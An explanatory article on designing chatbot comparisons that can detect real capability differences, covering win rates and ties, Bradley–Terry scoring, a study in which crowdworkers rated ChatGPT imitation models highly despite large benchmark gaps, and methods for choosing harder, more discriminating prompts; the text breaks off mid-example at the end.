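# Designing evaluations that detect capability differences between chatbots

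## What a chatbot comparison measures, and how it can miss a difference

A chatbot comparison tests which of two AI chat systems does better, and by how much. Companies run these tests before releasing a model, buyers run them before choosing one, and researchers use them to track progress. Usually someone gives both chatbots the same request, or prompt, and judges the two answers. A short test can easily end in a tie even when the systems differ greatly. When OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that the distinction between GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, "can be subtle" in casual conversation and "comes out when the complexity of the task reaches a sufficient threshold".

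OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 fit the remark. On a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. Yet when human labellers compared the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, they preferred GPT-4's on only 70.2% of them. (OpenAI did not state how it treated ties.) The gap was smaller still in votes by the public. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports on a website where visitors compare models without seeing their names. In 1,025 comparisons, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 beat the GPT-3.5 of the same month only 59% of the time. The two models' rates add up to 100%, so ties must have been either left out or split evenly.

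The bar exam figure has since been revised down. Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, traced the claim of a 90th-percentile score to a comparison with people who sat the Illinois exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing the previous July. Tech Brew (2024), reporting on the same research, put GPT-4 at about the 69th percentile of a recent July group. GPT-4 still ranks above GPT-3.5, because a stronger comparison group would lower GPT-3.5's percentile too. OpenAI also disclosed that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems during training, though it believed the results were representative. Percentiles and preference rates are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, a reader who knew only the 59% would have had little reason to expect such a large gap on a professional exam. OpenAI has replaced both models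 several times since, but evaluators still face the same problem.

### Capability, preference and usefulness

Part of the explanation is that the exam and the votes measured different things. *Capability* is what a model can do correctly, regardless of how its answers look or how much people like them. *Preference* is which answer people pick. *Usefulness* is how much better people do at their own tasks with the chatbot than they do without it or with a different one.

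Suppose a man wants to borrow 10,000 euros and has two offers, one at 6% a year over five years and one at 8% over three, both with equal monthly repayments. He asks two chatbots which loan will cost him less interest in total. The right answer is the three-year loan, at about 1,280 euros against 1,600 for the five-year loan. Chatbot A gives that answer in one dry sentence. Chatbot B wrongly picks the loan with the lower rate, but gives a friendly explanation with a table and a tip about early repayment.

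On this prompt, A showed greater capability, but a rater who doesn't do the calculation may well prefer B. Which chatbot is more useful depends on what borrowers do next. If the bank prints the total interest on each offer and borrowers go by that figure, they will take the cheaper loan whether they use A, B or no chatbot, so A's better arithmetic doesn't help them. If the bank had left the figure out, B could have cost them 320 euros. One pair of answers can therefore put A ahead on capability, B ahead on preference and neither ahead on usefulness, so calling one chatbot "better" is not very informative unless the evaluator says which of these is meant.

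### Pairwise comparisons and ties

Most evidence about preference comes from *pairwise comparisons*, in which a rater sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. If raters instead scored each answer, say from 1 to 10, one person's 7 could mean the same as another's 5. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs because they doubted they could hold thousands of strangers to a consistent grading scale.

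The *win rate* is the share of comparisons that a model wins. It looks like the simplest number in the field, and it is ambiguous until the evaluator has explained what happened to the ties. Take 100 comparisons in which A wins 42, B wins 28 and the raters call 30 a tie:

| What the evaluator does with the 30 ties | Calculation | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 42 / 70 | 60% |
| Gives half to each model | (42 + 15) / 100 | 57% |
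| Counts them as wins for A | (42 + 30) / 100 | 72% |
| Counts them as losses for A | 42 / 100 | 42% |

The same votes can make A look like a clear winner or a loser. The *preference margin*, δ, is a steadier figure. It is how far the win rate, excluding ties, is from 50%. Here δ is 10 percentage points.

Thirty ties in a hundred is realistic. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from the same website and found that roughly 30–40% of each were ties. It found little evidence that a tie means the two models are about equally good, since the gap between their ratings made hardly any difference to how often they tied. The prompts mattered more. A language model graded the prompts of 3,000 comparisons for difficulty, from 0 to 5, and ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts graded 0. A similar excess appeared on the most objective prompts,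 where two competent models tend to arrive at the same answer. The finding is modest, because the difficulty grades come from a model rather than from people and only the very easiest prompts stood out. But it suggests that a large number of ties may reflect the prompts more than the chatbots.

### How Arena works

The website behind these votes supplies much of the public evidence on how chatbots compare. It began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) records its move to its own site in September 2024. It then became known as LMArena, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. A visitor types in any prompt, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or, in the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, presses "tie"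 or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names in view do not count towards the ranking. Since May 2026 the ranking has also drawn on ordinary chats, and the site turns a tenth of these into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation; the scoring now corrects for both biases. By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had gathered over 82 million votes.

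These votes record preference. A visitor who asks about something unfamiliar can judge how an answer reads more easily than whether it is true. In July 2026, Arena began scoring accuracy separately, after labelling more than two million factual claims in models' answers. It also began publishing a combined ranking in which accuracy has a default weight of 25%. This ranking would be unnecessary if the votes already captured correctness.

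### From votes to scores

With two models, a win rate is enough. With dozens, most pairs meet seldom or never, and an evaluator needs some way to place them all on one scale. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. If A's score is d points above B's, the probability p that A wins is

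p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The number 400 is a convention borrowed from chess, and it means that a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Rankings often centre their scores on 1500, as *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) does. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding a thousand points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

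For a gap of 5 points, the exponent is −5/400, or −0.0125, and 10 to that power is about 0.972, so p = 1/1.972, or 50.7%. In a thousand comparisons, the better model would win about 507 and lose 493. For a gap of 105 points, the exponent is −0.2625 and 10 to that power is about 0.546, so p = 1/1.546, or 64.7%. The margin δ is 0.7 percentage points for the 5-point gap and 14.7 for the 105-point gap.

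Gaps of a few points are common near the top of the table. A list of text scores that Arena published around September 2026 had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500. Qwen3-30B, which costs about a twentieth as much to use as Muse Spark, scored 1382. By the formula, voters would pick Muse Spark over Qwen3-30B about 66% of the time, so even with a 118-point gap, the weaker model would win about one comparison in three.

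The 2024 votes allow a rough check of the formula. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, beat the June 2023 version at a rate of 68%, or odds of 2.13 to one. The June version beat GPT-3.5 at a rate of 59%, or 1.44 to one. If a single score per model is enough, the odds should multiply, so GPT-4 Turbo should beat GPT-3.5 at about 3.06 to one, or 75%. Chiang and colleagues report a close figure, 77%, from 1,991 comparisons of that pair. But this checks only an average over whatever people happened to ask. A model that is better than its rival at programming but worse at fiction can end up with the same score.

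The Bradley–Terry model also does not allow for ties. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Chiang and colleagues counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, so p predicts a win rate with ties split. This pulls the two models' scores together. Some extensions of the model give ties their own probability. In the two best known, from 1967 and 1970, ties become more likely as the scores get closer, but Tang and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. When Tang and colleagues left ties out of the score updates, the ratings predicted later votes slightly better, by 0.5 to 3% in relative terms depending on the rating system. An evaluator who splits ties on a set of easy prompts is therefore likely to understate the gap between the models.

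### Sensitivity and validity

When two models tie in a comparison, they may be equal, or the test may have been too weak to tell them apart. A test's *sensitivity*, which statisticians call power, is the chance that it detects a real difference. It depends on both the test and the size of the difference. With a gap of 105 points and ten decisive votes, the better model has about a one in four chance of failing to win a majority. With a gap of 5 points, ten votes are hardly better than a coin toss at identifying the better model.

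Since November 2025, Arena has given each model a "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst rank it could hold given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores, and it treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Such a tie means that the votes so far do not separate the models, though more votes might.

*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its result is said to show. It differs from sensitivity, and more votes do not improve it. A million votes from people who never check the arithmetic would detect a tiny difference in how much borrowers like the two loan answers, but would still be a poor test of which chatbot can calculate the interest. Ten hard sums with known answers would be a fair test of that skill, but could easily miss a small difference between the chatbots.

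A real difference in capability can disappear from a comparison in four ways:

- The prompts are too easy, so both models get them right and the rater has nothing to choose between.
- The prompts are familiar, so the weaker model can reproduce from its training an answer that it could not have worked out.
- The raters cannot see the errors, so a wrong answer that reads well passes for a good one.
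- There are too few judgments, so the luck of the draw hides the better model's lead.

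## A case in which crowdworkers missed a large gap

In early 2023, several research groups tried to copy ChatGPT cheaply. Meta had released LLaMA, a family of base models, which can continue a text but have had little or no training in answering requests. Researchers fine-tuned LLaMA, meaning they trained it further, on answers that ChatGPT had given to other people. Fine-tuning on another model's answers is known as imitation. The first results suggested that a small, cheap model could nearly match ChatGPT.

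### The claims about Vicuna and Koala

The best-known claim was about Vicuna, a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, and a rough measure of a model's size). LMSYS fine-tuned it for about $300 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), put the model at more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. The figure came from using GPT-4 as a *model judge*, a language model that takes the place of a human rater. For each of 80 questions, GPT-4 scored both chatbots' answers out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

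Such a ratio means little unless we know what a poor chatbot would score. In another comparison on the same questions, GPT-4 gave the original LLaMA-13B 513 points, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, although LLaMA had hardly any training in answering requests. Vicuna also looked weaker when the results were counted by question, as GPT-4 rated its answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of them. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

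In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley (2023) made a more cautious claim about a similar model, also called Koala. About 100 *crowdworkers*, people paid per task through an online platform and usually without expertise in the subject, compared its answers with those of other chatbots. On 180 queries from real users, they rated Koala's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's in over half the cases. Geng and colleagues also warned that small models might pick up the confident style of larger ones before they pick up the accuracy. Many of the same researchers then tested whether that had happened.

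### The experiment

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024, first posted in May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters. To imitate ChatGPT broadly, they gathered about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. For narrow imitation, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers and trained separate models on those.

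They then compared the broad imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, after removing any that closely resembled the training data. Each rater saw a prompt and two unlabelled answers in random order, and picked the one with the better "overall subjective quality" or called them equal. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. The 71 crowdworkers were paid roughly $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

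The researchers also ran *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Natural Questions asks for facts that can be found in Wikipedia, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly. The scores were:

| Training | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |
| *ChatGPT, for comparison* | *31* | *31* |

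Narrow imitation closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13B base model and ChatGPT, but broad imitation, which the raters had rated highly, widened the gap by 5 points.

Some of that change may reflect something other than knowledge. Exact matching penalises a chatty answer even if it contains the right name, and Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training and the format of the benchmarks. The narrow model had been trained on that format, and its 6,000 questions were based on examples from the benchmark's own validation set. But ChatGPT is also a conversational model, and it scored 31 under the same grading.

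On three other benchmarks, broad imitation brought no improvement or a decline, however much data the researchers added. These were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They published these results only as graphs, but Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give figures for a similar experiment with the same 13B base model:

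| Benchmark | Base model | After training on shared chatbot conversations | ChatGPT | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 | 27% |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | 27.0 | 76.0 | 20% |
| HumanEval (best of ten attempts) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 88.4 | 9% |

These figures are more favorable to imitation, which helped on all three. The effect seems to depend on the details of the training. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) lists Koala slightly below its base model on MMLU, with 44.7 to the base model's 47.0, and Vicuna slightly above it, with 52.1. Both were far below GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model ChatGPT then used, which scored 70.0.

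### What the imitation models had learned

To find out why the raters were so positive, Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's in form. ChatGPT rarely answers a prompt the same way twice, so they also compared two of its answers to the same prompt, which gave a rough ceiling for how much similarity to expect.

| Measure | Base model | Imitation model | Second ChatGPT answer |
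|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation of answer length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The imitation model's answers had little room left to improve in form, which can mislead raters. For example, ChatGPT and the imitation model were both asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, another method by which a program learns from rewards. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and had an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a conclusion. The imitation model's answer had the same layout but was wrong throughout. One error was the claim that REINFORCE uses a separate "critic" for each action, when the standard version has no critic. A rater would have to know the subject or look it up to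 notice the errors.

### How the design hid the gap

The researchers removed coding prompts because crowdworkers could not reliably review the answers. That was reasonable, but it excluded a field in which ChatGPT solved 88% of the tasks and an imitation model solved 34%, according to Wang and colleagues. The result therefore applies only to tasks that non-programmers can judge.

Even with those prompts put back, a reader would have needed a separate score for coding to see the problem. In a sample of 50 of the shared conversations, 16% of the requests were about coding. If coding had made up 16% of the test too, and programmers had rated the imitation model equal or better on only 30% of those prompts, the overall figure would have dropped from 70% to about 64%.

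The phrase "equal or better" also does a lot of work, because it counts every tie as a success. Gudibande and colleagues do not report how the 70% divides into wins and ties. Here are three invented splits that all produce it:

| Imitation model wins | Ties | ChatGPT wins | Imitation model "equal or better" | ChatGPT "equal or better" | Imitation model's win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
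| 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% | 70% | 55% | 60% |

In the first row, the imitation model loses three decisive comparisons for every two it wins, a preference margin δ of −10 points, but its headline figure is still 70%. Two equally good chatbots would each score 50% plus half the share of ties. With half of all comparisons tied, each would score 75%, so 70% would be below the score expected for equal quality.

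It is unknown which row is closest to the truth. Tang and colleagues found ties in 30–40% of public votes, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* reports ties in 20.4% of 1.37 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena. If the crowdworkers chose ties about that often, they rated the imitation model at least as highly as ChatGPT. In that case, the raters saw little difference between the two, and the result was not caused by the counting method.

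Sample size was not the fault either. For a share of 70% on 255 prompts, the standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 255) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. The true share for prompts and raters of this kind therefore probably lies between 64% and 76%. Ten times as many prompts would have narrowed that to roughly 68–72% and left the same impression. Even in the first row of the table, the 128 or so decisive prompts would have been enough to show ChatGPT ahead, since a win rate of 40% would lie more than two standard errors below 50%.

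The crowdworkers did detect some differences between models. Their ratings rose with the size of the base model, while extra imitation data soon stopped affecting them. GPT-4 showed the same two trends when it judged responses to the same prompts, but it preferred ChatGPT somewhat more strongly than the crowdworkers did.

### Were the raters wrong?

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that confident, well-structured answers misled the crowdworkers. But the crowdworkers may have judged correctly. The base models often failed to do what the prompt asked, while the imitation models stayed on task, which is a real gain in capability. Broad imitation also made answers less toxic and improved summaries of news articles. It raised the 13B model's score for word overlap with a reference summary from 27 to 31, compared with ChatGPT's 40. If most of the 255 prompts were everyday requests that needed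 little knowledge, the imitation model may have handled many of them about as well as ChatGPT did.

The discrepancy could come from errors that the crowdworkers overlooked, from prompts on which there were few errors to find, or from both. The experiment isn't enough to determine which, because nobody checked the facts in the answers that the crowdworkers compared, and the benchmarks used different questions. Having experts grade the same 255 pairs would have separated the two explanations.

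Data from Chatbot Arena suggest that both played a part. Its visitors were not selected for expertise either, but they wrote their own prompts, including coding questions. By June 2023, LMSYS had given Koala-13B an Elo rating of 992, Vicuna-13B 1061 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 1130. Elo ratings predict results with the same formula as Bradley–Terry scores. By that formula, GPT-3.5 Turbo would beat Koala about 69% of the time and Vicuna about 60%, counting a tie as half a win. So ordinary people could see a gap on prompts they chose, though a 60–40 lead over Vicuna is still little indication of an 18-point gap on MMLU.

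Results also depend on what raters are asked. Wang and colleagues asked 18 researchers and students whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it addressed the request and had no significant errors. A 65B model trained on human-written data did better on this measure than a 7B model trained partly on the output of OpenAI's models. GPT-4, judging by pairwise preference, had ranked the 7B model higher.

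Gudibande and colleagues note that benchmark questions may have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would inflate its scores and exaggerate the gap. This could explain part of the gap, but hardly a difference of 54 points in programming. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern and point out that ChatGPT also led in their human comparisons. Gudibande and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only simple ways of collecting data and only one way of learning from it, direct training on ChatGPT's answers. This leaves open whether better imitation was possible, but it doesn't cast doubt on the measured gap.

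### What became of the claim about imitation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a *reasoning model*, one that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 of that model's outputs, a process usually called distillation. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the version with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5%. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model that did not reason in this way, scored 9.3%.

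AIME scores for such models are noisy. When *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reran DeepSeek's 1.5B version with 16 random seeds, its scores ranged from 18.3% to 36.7%. But even the lowest score is about twice GPT-4o's, so noise does not explain the gain.

The amount of data still matters, as Gudibande and colleagues argued. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's models with others trained on a small, carefully chosen set of reasoning examples. At 7B parameters, the model trained on the small set scored 10% on AIME, while DeepSeek's scored 37%. Their scores on easier mathematics were closer, at 74% and 88%.

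Companies now treat imitation as a threat. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that many show users only a brief summary of a model's reasoning, so that competitors cannot train on the full text. Summaries may not be enough to prevent imitation. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a model that reconstructs plausible reasoning from the answers and summaries alone. Other models improved substantially in mathematics, science and programming after training on these reconstructions.

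The pessimistic view of 2023, that imitation passes on a model's style but little of its ability, therefore no longer holds for reasoning. It is less clear whether it holds for factual knowledge. DeepSeek reported results for its distilled models only on mathematics, science and programming, not on a test of factual recall such as Natural Questions. The 7B version, which had easily beaten GPT-4o at mathematics, only matched it on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, which depend more on knowledge (49.1% against 49.9%).

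The finding about measurement still holds, because it requires only that the models of 2023 impressed crowdworkers while remaining far behind ChatGPT on questions with known answers. A model that had caught up could have scored the same 70%. Statistical corrections can remove some of the advantage of style, but Gudibande and colleagues recommended changing the test itself by using expert raters and much harder prompts.

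## Choosing prompts hard enough to separate the models

Easy prompts give two competent models little chance to differ, and they move the overall result towards a tie even when one model clearly wins on the hard prompts.

### How easy prompts dilute a difference

Suppose that A wins 70% of the comparisons on a tenth of the prompts, and that the two models are even on the rest. A's overall win rate is then

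0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 50% = 52%

On the separating prompts the margin δ is 0.20, but over the whole test it is only 0.02, which takes about a hundred times as many judgments to detect. In general, the overall margin is the average of the margins on each kind of prompt, weighted by that kind's share w of the judgments:

δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …

Margins in opposite directions cancel, so a lead in one field can offset a deficit in another.

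Since δ excludes ties, the weights are shares of the decisive judgments. If raters declare a tie on half of the easy prompts, 45 of 100 comparisons are ties and 55 are decisive. A wins an average of 29.5 of the decisive comparisons, or 53.6%. Dropping the ties therefore reduces the dilution slightly, but the evaluator has still paid for 45 judgments that favoured neither model.

Trivial prompts diluted the votes on Chatbot Arena, where many first-time visitors typed little more than "hello". *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes how the site limited its thousand or so most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences each, which alone removed 8.6% of the votes.

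### Arena-Hard and the Hard Prompts category

Removing greetings is easy. To find the prompts that do separate models, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built an automatic pipeline and used it to make a benchmark called Arena-Hard. It works in five steps:

1. **Collect.** They took 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removed duplicates, conversations with more than one turn and anything not in English.
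2. **Cluster.** A program turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped prompts with similar numbers. This produced 4,000 topics.
3. **Score.** GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt against seven criteria: whether it asks for a specific output, needs knowledge of a field, is complex, involves problem-solving, calls for creativity, demands technical accuracy and has a real-world application. A prompt's score is the number of criteria it meets.
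4. **Filter.** They dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, which left just over 500 topics.
5. **Sample.** They drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics, or 500 in total.

Scoring all the prompts cost about $500. On a sample of 200, GPT-4 Turbo's labels matched the majority label from three other models 85.6% of the time, but this doesn't measure agreement with people.

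Li and colleagues also proposed a measure of *separability* for a whole benchmark. They recalculated every model's score many times on random resamples of the judgments to get a 95% confidence interval for each. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. The first two rows below cover the same 20 models, or 190 pairs. The last two use WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compare prompts the pipeline selected with a random sample of the same size. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers for Arena-Hard and for both WildChat sets.

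| Benchmark | Prompts per model | Separability | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 87.4% | 0.93 |
| MT-Bench, an older benchmark | 160 | 22.6% | 0.90 |
| WildChat, chosen by the pipeline | 250 | 86.7% | 0.92 |
| WildChat, chosen at random | 250 | 75.6% | 0.46 |

The contrast between Arena-Hard and MT-Bench overstates the effect of choosing prompts, because Arena-Hard is also three times as large and scores answers differently. In the WildChat comparison, which is fairer, selecting prompts raised separability by only 11 points but doubled the correlation with human rankings. The random prompts separated three-quarters of the pairs with confidence, but often in a different order from human voters. High separability therefore indicates that a benchmark is sensitive, but not that it is valid. The ranking may have been poor because the judge had little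 besides style to judge by on easy prompts.

In May 2024, Chatbot Arena applied the same seven criteria to its public ranking. Meta's Llama-3-70B labelled over a million prompts, and the roughly 20% that met at least six criteria formed a new Hard Prompts category. The ranking itself still used visitors' votes rather than a model judge.

In the best-known result, the small model Llama-3-8B ranked about level with the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on English prompts in general, but well below it on hard English prompts. The general ranking alone would have suggested that a model with 8 billion parameters had caught up with GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi-3, another small model but one trained for reasoning, moved up in the ranking on hard prompts, so size alone did not determine how a model's position changed.

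The criteria describe a prompt's features, and a prompt can meet most of them without being difficult for a current model. One example with a score of 6 is to integrate e^(−x²) over the real line, a standard textbook exercise whose answer a model may have memorised. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the criteria may favour technical fields. A request for tactful advice about a family dispute would probably score low, even if it is hard to answer well.

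### Choosing prompts by how the answers differ

An evaluator can look at how the two models respond to a prompt instead of judging the prompt itself. A chatbot usually gives a different answer each time it gets the same prompt, so Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, showed raters five pairs of summaries for each of 100 news articles. Each pair contained one summary from each of the same two models. Raters picked the same model in all five pairs for only 46% of the articles. For most articles, then, the result of a single comparison could have depended on which summaries the raters saw.

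Their measure of separability applies to a single prompt. They sample five answers from each model and calculate how similar the answers are, both within each model and between the two:

separability = max(s_AA, s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA is the average similarity among A's own answers, s_BB is the same for B, and s_AB is the average similarity between an answer from A and one from B. Suppose s_AA is 0.9 and s_BB is 0.7. If s_AB is 0.3, separability is 0.6, and a rater should find it easy to tell the models apart. If s_AB is 0.8, separability is only 0.1.

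To test the separability measure, Ghosh and colleagues collected 600 sets of five judgments. When separability was below about 0.2, most sets were inconsistent, meaning that the rater preferred each model at least once. At around 0.4, fewer than half were. Separability also varied with the task. Between GPT-3.5 and the 7B version of Vicuna, it averaged 0.21 on news summaries and 0.31 on summaries of chat conversations. When the two models translated into English, they were easier to tell apart on Czech text (0.46) than on German text (0.38), a language with more training data.

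*Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method for reducing ties. It ranks prompts by how far the two models' outputs diverge, using the probabilities that each model gives to the words of its own answer. Raters then judged the pairs. The fifth of the prompts with the most divergence produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection when comparing two sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and 22% fewer when comparing two sizes of another model, Dolly. The method helped less across model families. Ties between Flan-T5 and Dolly rose by 1.4% with the same measure and fell by about 10% with an alternative one. Boubdir and colleagues point out that models from different families tie less often to begin with, so there is less to gain.

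Both methods find prompts on which the answers differ, but answers can differ for reasons unrelated to capability. On two of the tasks that Ghosh and colleagues examined, some prompts had high separability because the instructions didn't specify a length and one model wrote much more than the other. Fewer ties don't guarantee better judgments either, since a rater who prefers long answers will readily pick a winner on those prompts.

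A more recent experiment suggests that difference in wording is a poor guide to choosing prompts. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, replayed three large collections of comparisons and counted how many judgments each method of choosing prompts needed to identify a winner. Choosing prompts whose answers had the fewest words in common beat random choice in only 41–44% of trials. Using a language model to predict raters' preferences from the prompt and earlier results, without access to the answers, beat random choice in 57–59% of trials. The experiment shows that dissimilar answers are not necessarily informative, though it doesn't refute the two earlier methods, which use other measures of difference. Even the best method had only a modest advantage over random choice.

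### Item response theory

Exam boards have dealt with this problem for decades. *Item response theory* is a statistical method that estimates how able the test takers are and how informative each question is, both from the same set of results. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test taker gets a question right is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − b)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and α is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Take two models with abilities of 0 and 1:

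| Question | α | b | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable difficulty, high discrimination | 2 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% |
| Suitable difficulty, low discrimination | 0.5 | 0.5 | 44% | 56% |
| Too easy | 2 | −3 | over 99% | over 99% |
| Too hard | 2 | 4 | under 1% | under 1% |

The last row shows why choosing the hardest prompts available may not separate the models. If both models fail, the evaluator learns as little as if both had succeeded.

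*Item Response Theory for Efficient Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2020) adapts the method to pairwise comparisons. Here θ is the difference in quality between two chatbots, A and B. Three raters compare the chatbots' responses to each prompt, and the prompt's score is the number who prefer B minus the number who prefer A, from −3 to 3. The formula gives the probability that the score reaches a given level c, with a separate difficulty b for each level.

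One study had results from 20 comparisons on 200 handwritten prompts. It used 19 of the comparisons to choose the most discriminating prompts and tested them on the twentieth. The best 100 prompts gave as precise an estimate as all 200, while a random 100 gave a clearly less precise one. In another set, 1,000 prompts could be cut to 150 with negligible loss. The most discriminating prompts were usually not the most difficult ones.

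The chatbots of 2020 were very weak by current standards, but the better ones needed different prompts to distinguish them, and this finding matters more as models improve. The prompt "my name is david . what is my name ?" could expose a poor system, but two good ones would both pass, and only something like a question about the purpose of intelligence might separate them. A set of prompts that worked well last year may therefore be too easy now. The method's main drawback is that it needs many judgments from earlier comparisons before it can identify good prompts.

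Questions that strong models get wrong may also have faulty answer keys. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied the results of 114 models on about 21,000 questions. They added a parameter for a question's ceiling, the highest success rate that even an extremely able model could reach. When the key is wrong, better models agree with it less often, so the data fit a ceiling of zero better than a ceiling of one. GPT-5.4, combining the verdicts of several strong models, judged 81% of the questions with this pattern to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. In one case, the answer marked as better claimed that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. An evaluator who keeps whatever the best models fail will collect such questions, and should have someone check the key first.

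### When the search is worth the effort

All these methods assume that a minority of prompts accounts for most of the difference between two models. If every kind of prompt instead shows a margin of about 3 points, no choice among them will produce a margin of 20. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) proves that in this case no way of distributing the judgments is substantially better than judging each kind in proportion to its natural share.

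If the difference between the models is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, screening helps. The evaluator spends a small part of the budget on every kind, keeps the 10–30% with the largest margins and spends the rest on those. Lee found that the difference was spread out in most comparisons on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, with occasional exceptions.

Lee also argues that a carefully written set of prompts can enlarge the margins because it reduces the variation between prompts. Prompt-level variance was 1.5 times lower on MT-Bench than on Chatbot Arena, but the median margin was also smaller, at 0.285 compared with 0.321. These figures come from different sets of model pairs, so the comparison is inconclusive. It is sensible to pilot a few dozen judgments on both ordinary and hard prompts before paying for a large test of either.

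### Expert prompts on Arena

The largest public test of harder prompts comes from Arena, formerly LMArena. In November 2025, it introduced the Arena Expert category, described in LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, checks whether each prompt shows expert reasoning or knowledge. About 5.5% of prompts pass, whereas the Hard Prompts category by then included about a third.

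LMArena tested whether its new category of expert prompts separates models better by comparing it with hard prompts and with all prompts. It used the same number of votes for each set, because a smaller sample spreads scores out through chance alone. The scores of the top 30 models spanned 56 points on all prompts, 66 on hard prompts and 84 on expert prompts. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the top model would beat the thirtieth 58% of the time on all prompts and 62% on expert prompts, which is a real but moderate improvement in separation.

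Individual pairs can differ much more. Arena published a follow-up on 18 December 2025, LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which covers 139 models with scores of at least 1300, after a correction for style. Its most dramatic example compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with xAI's Grok 4.1:

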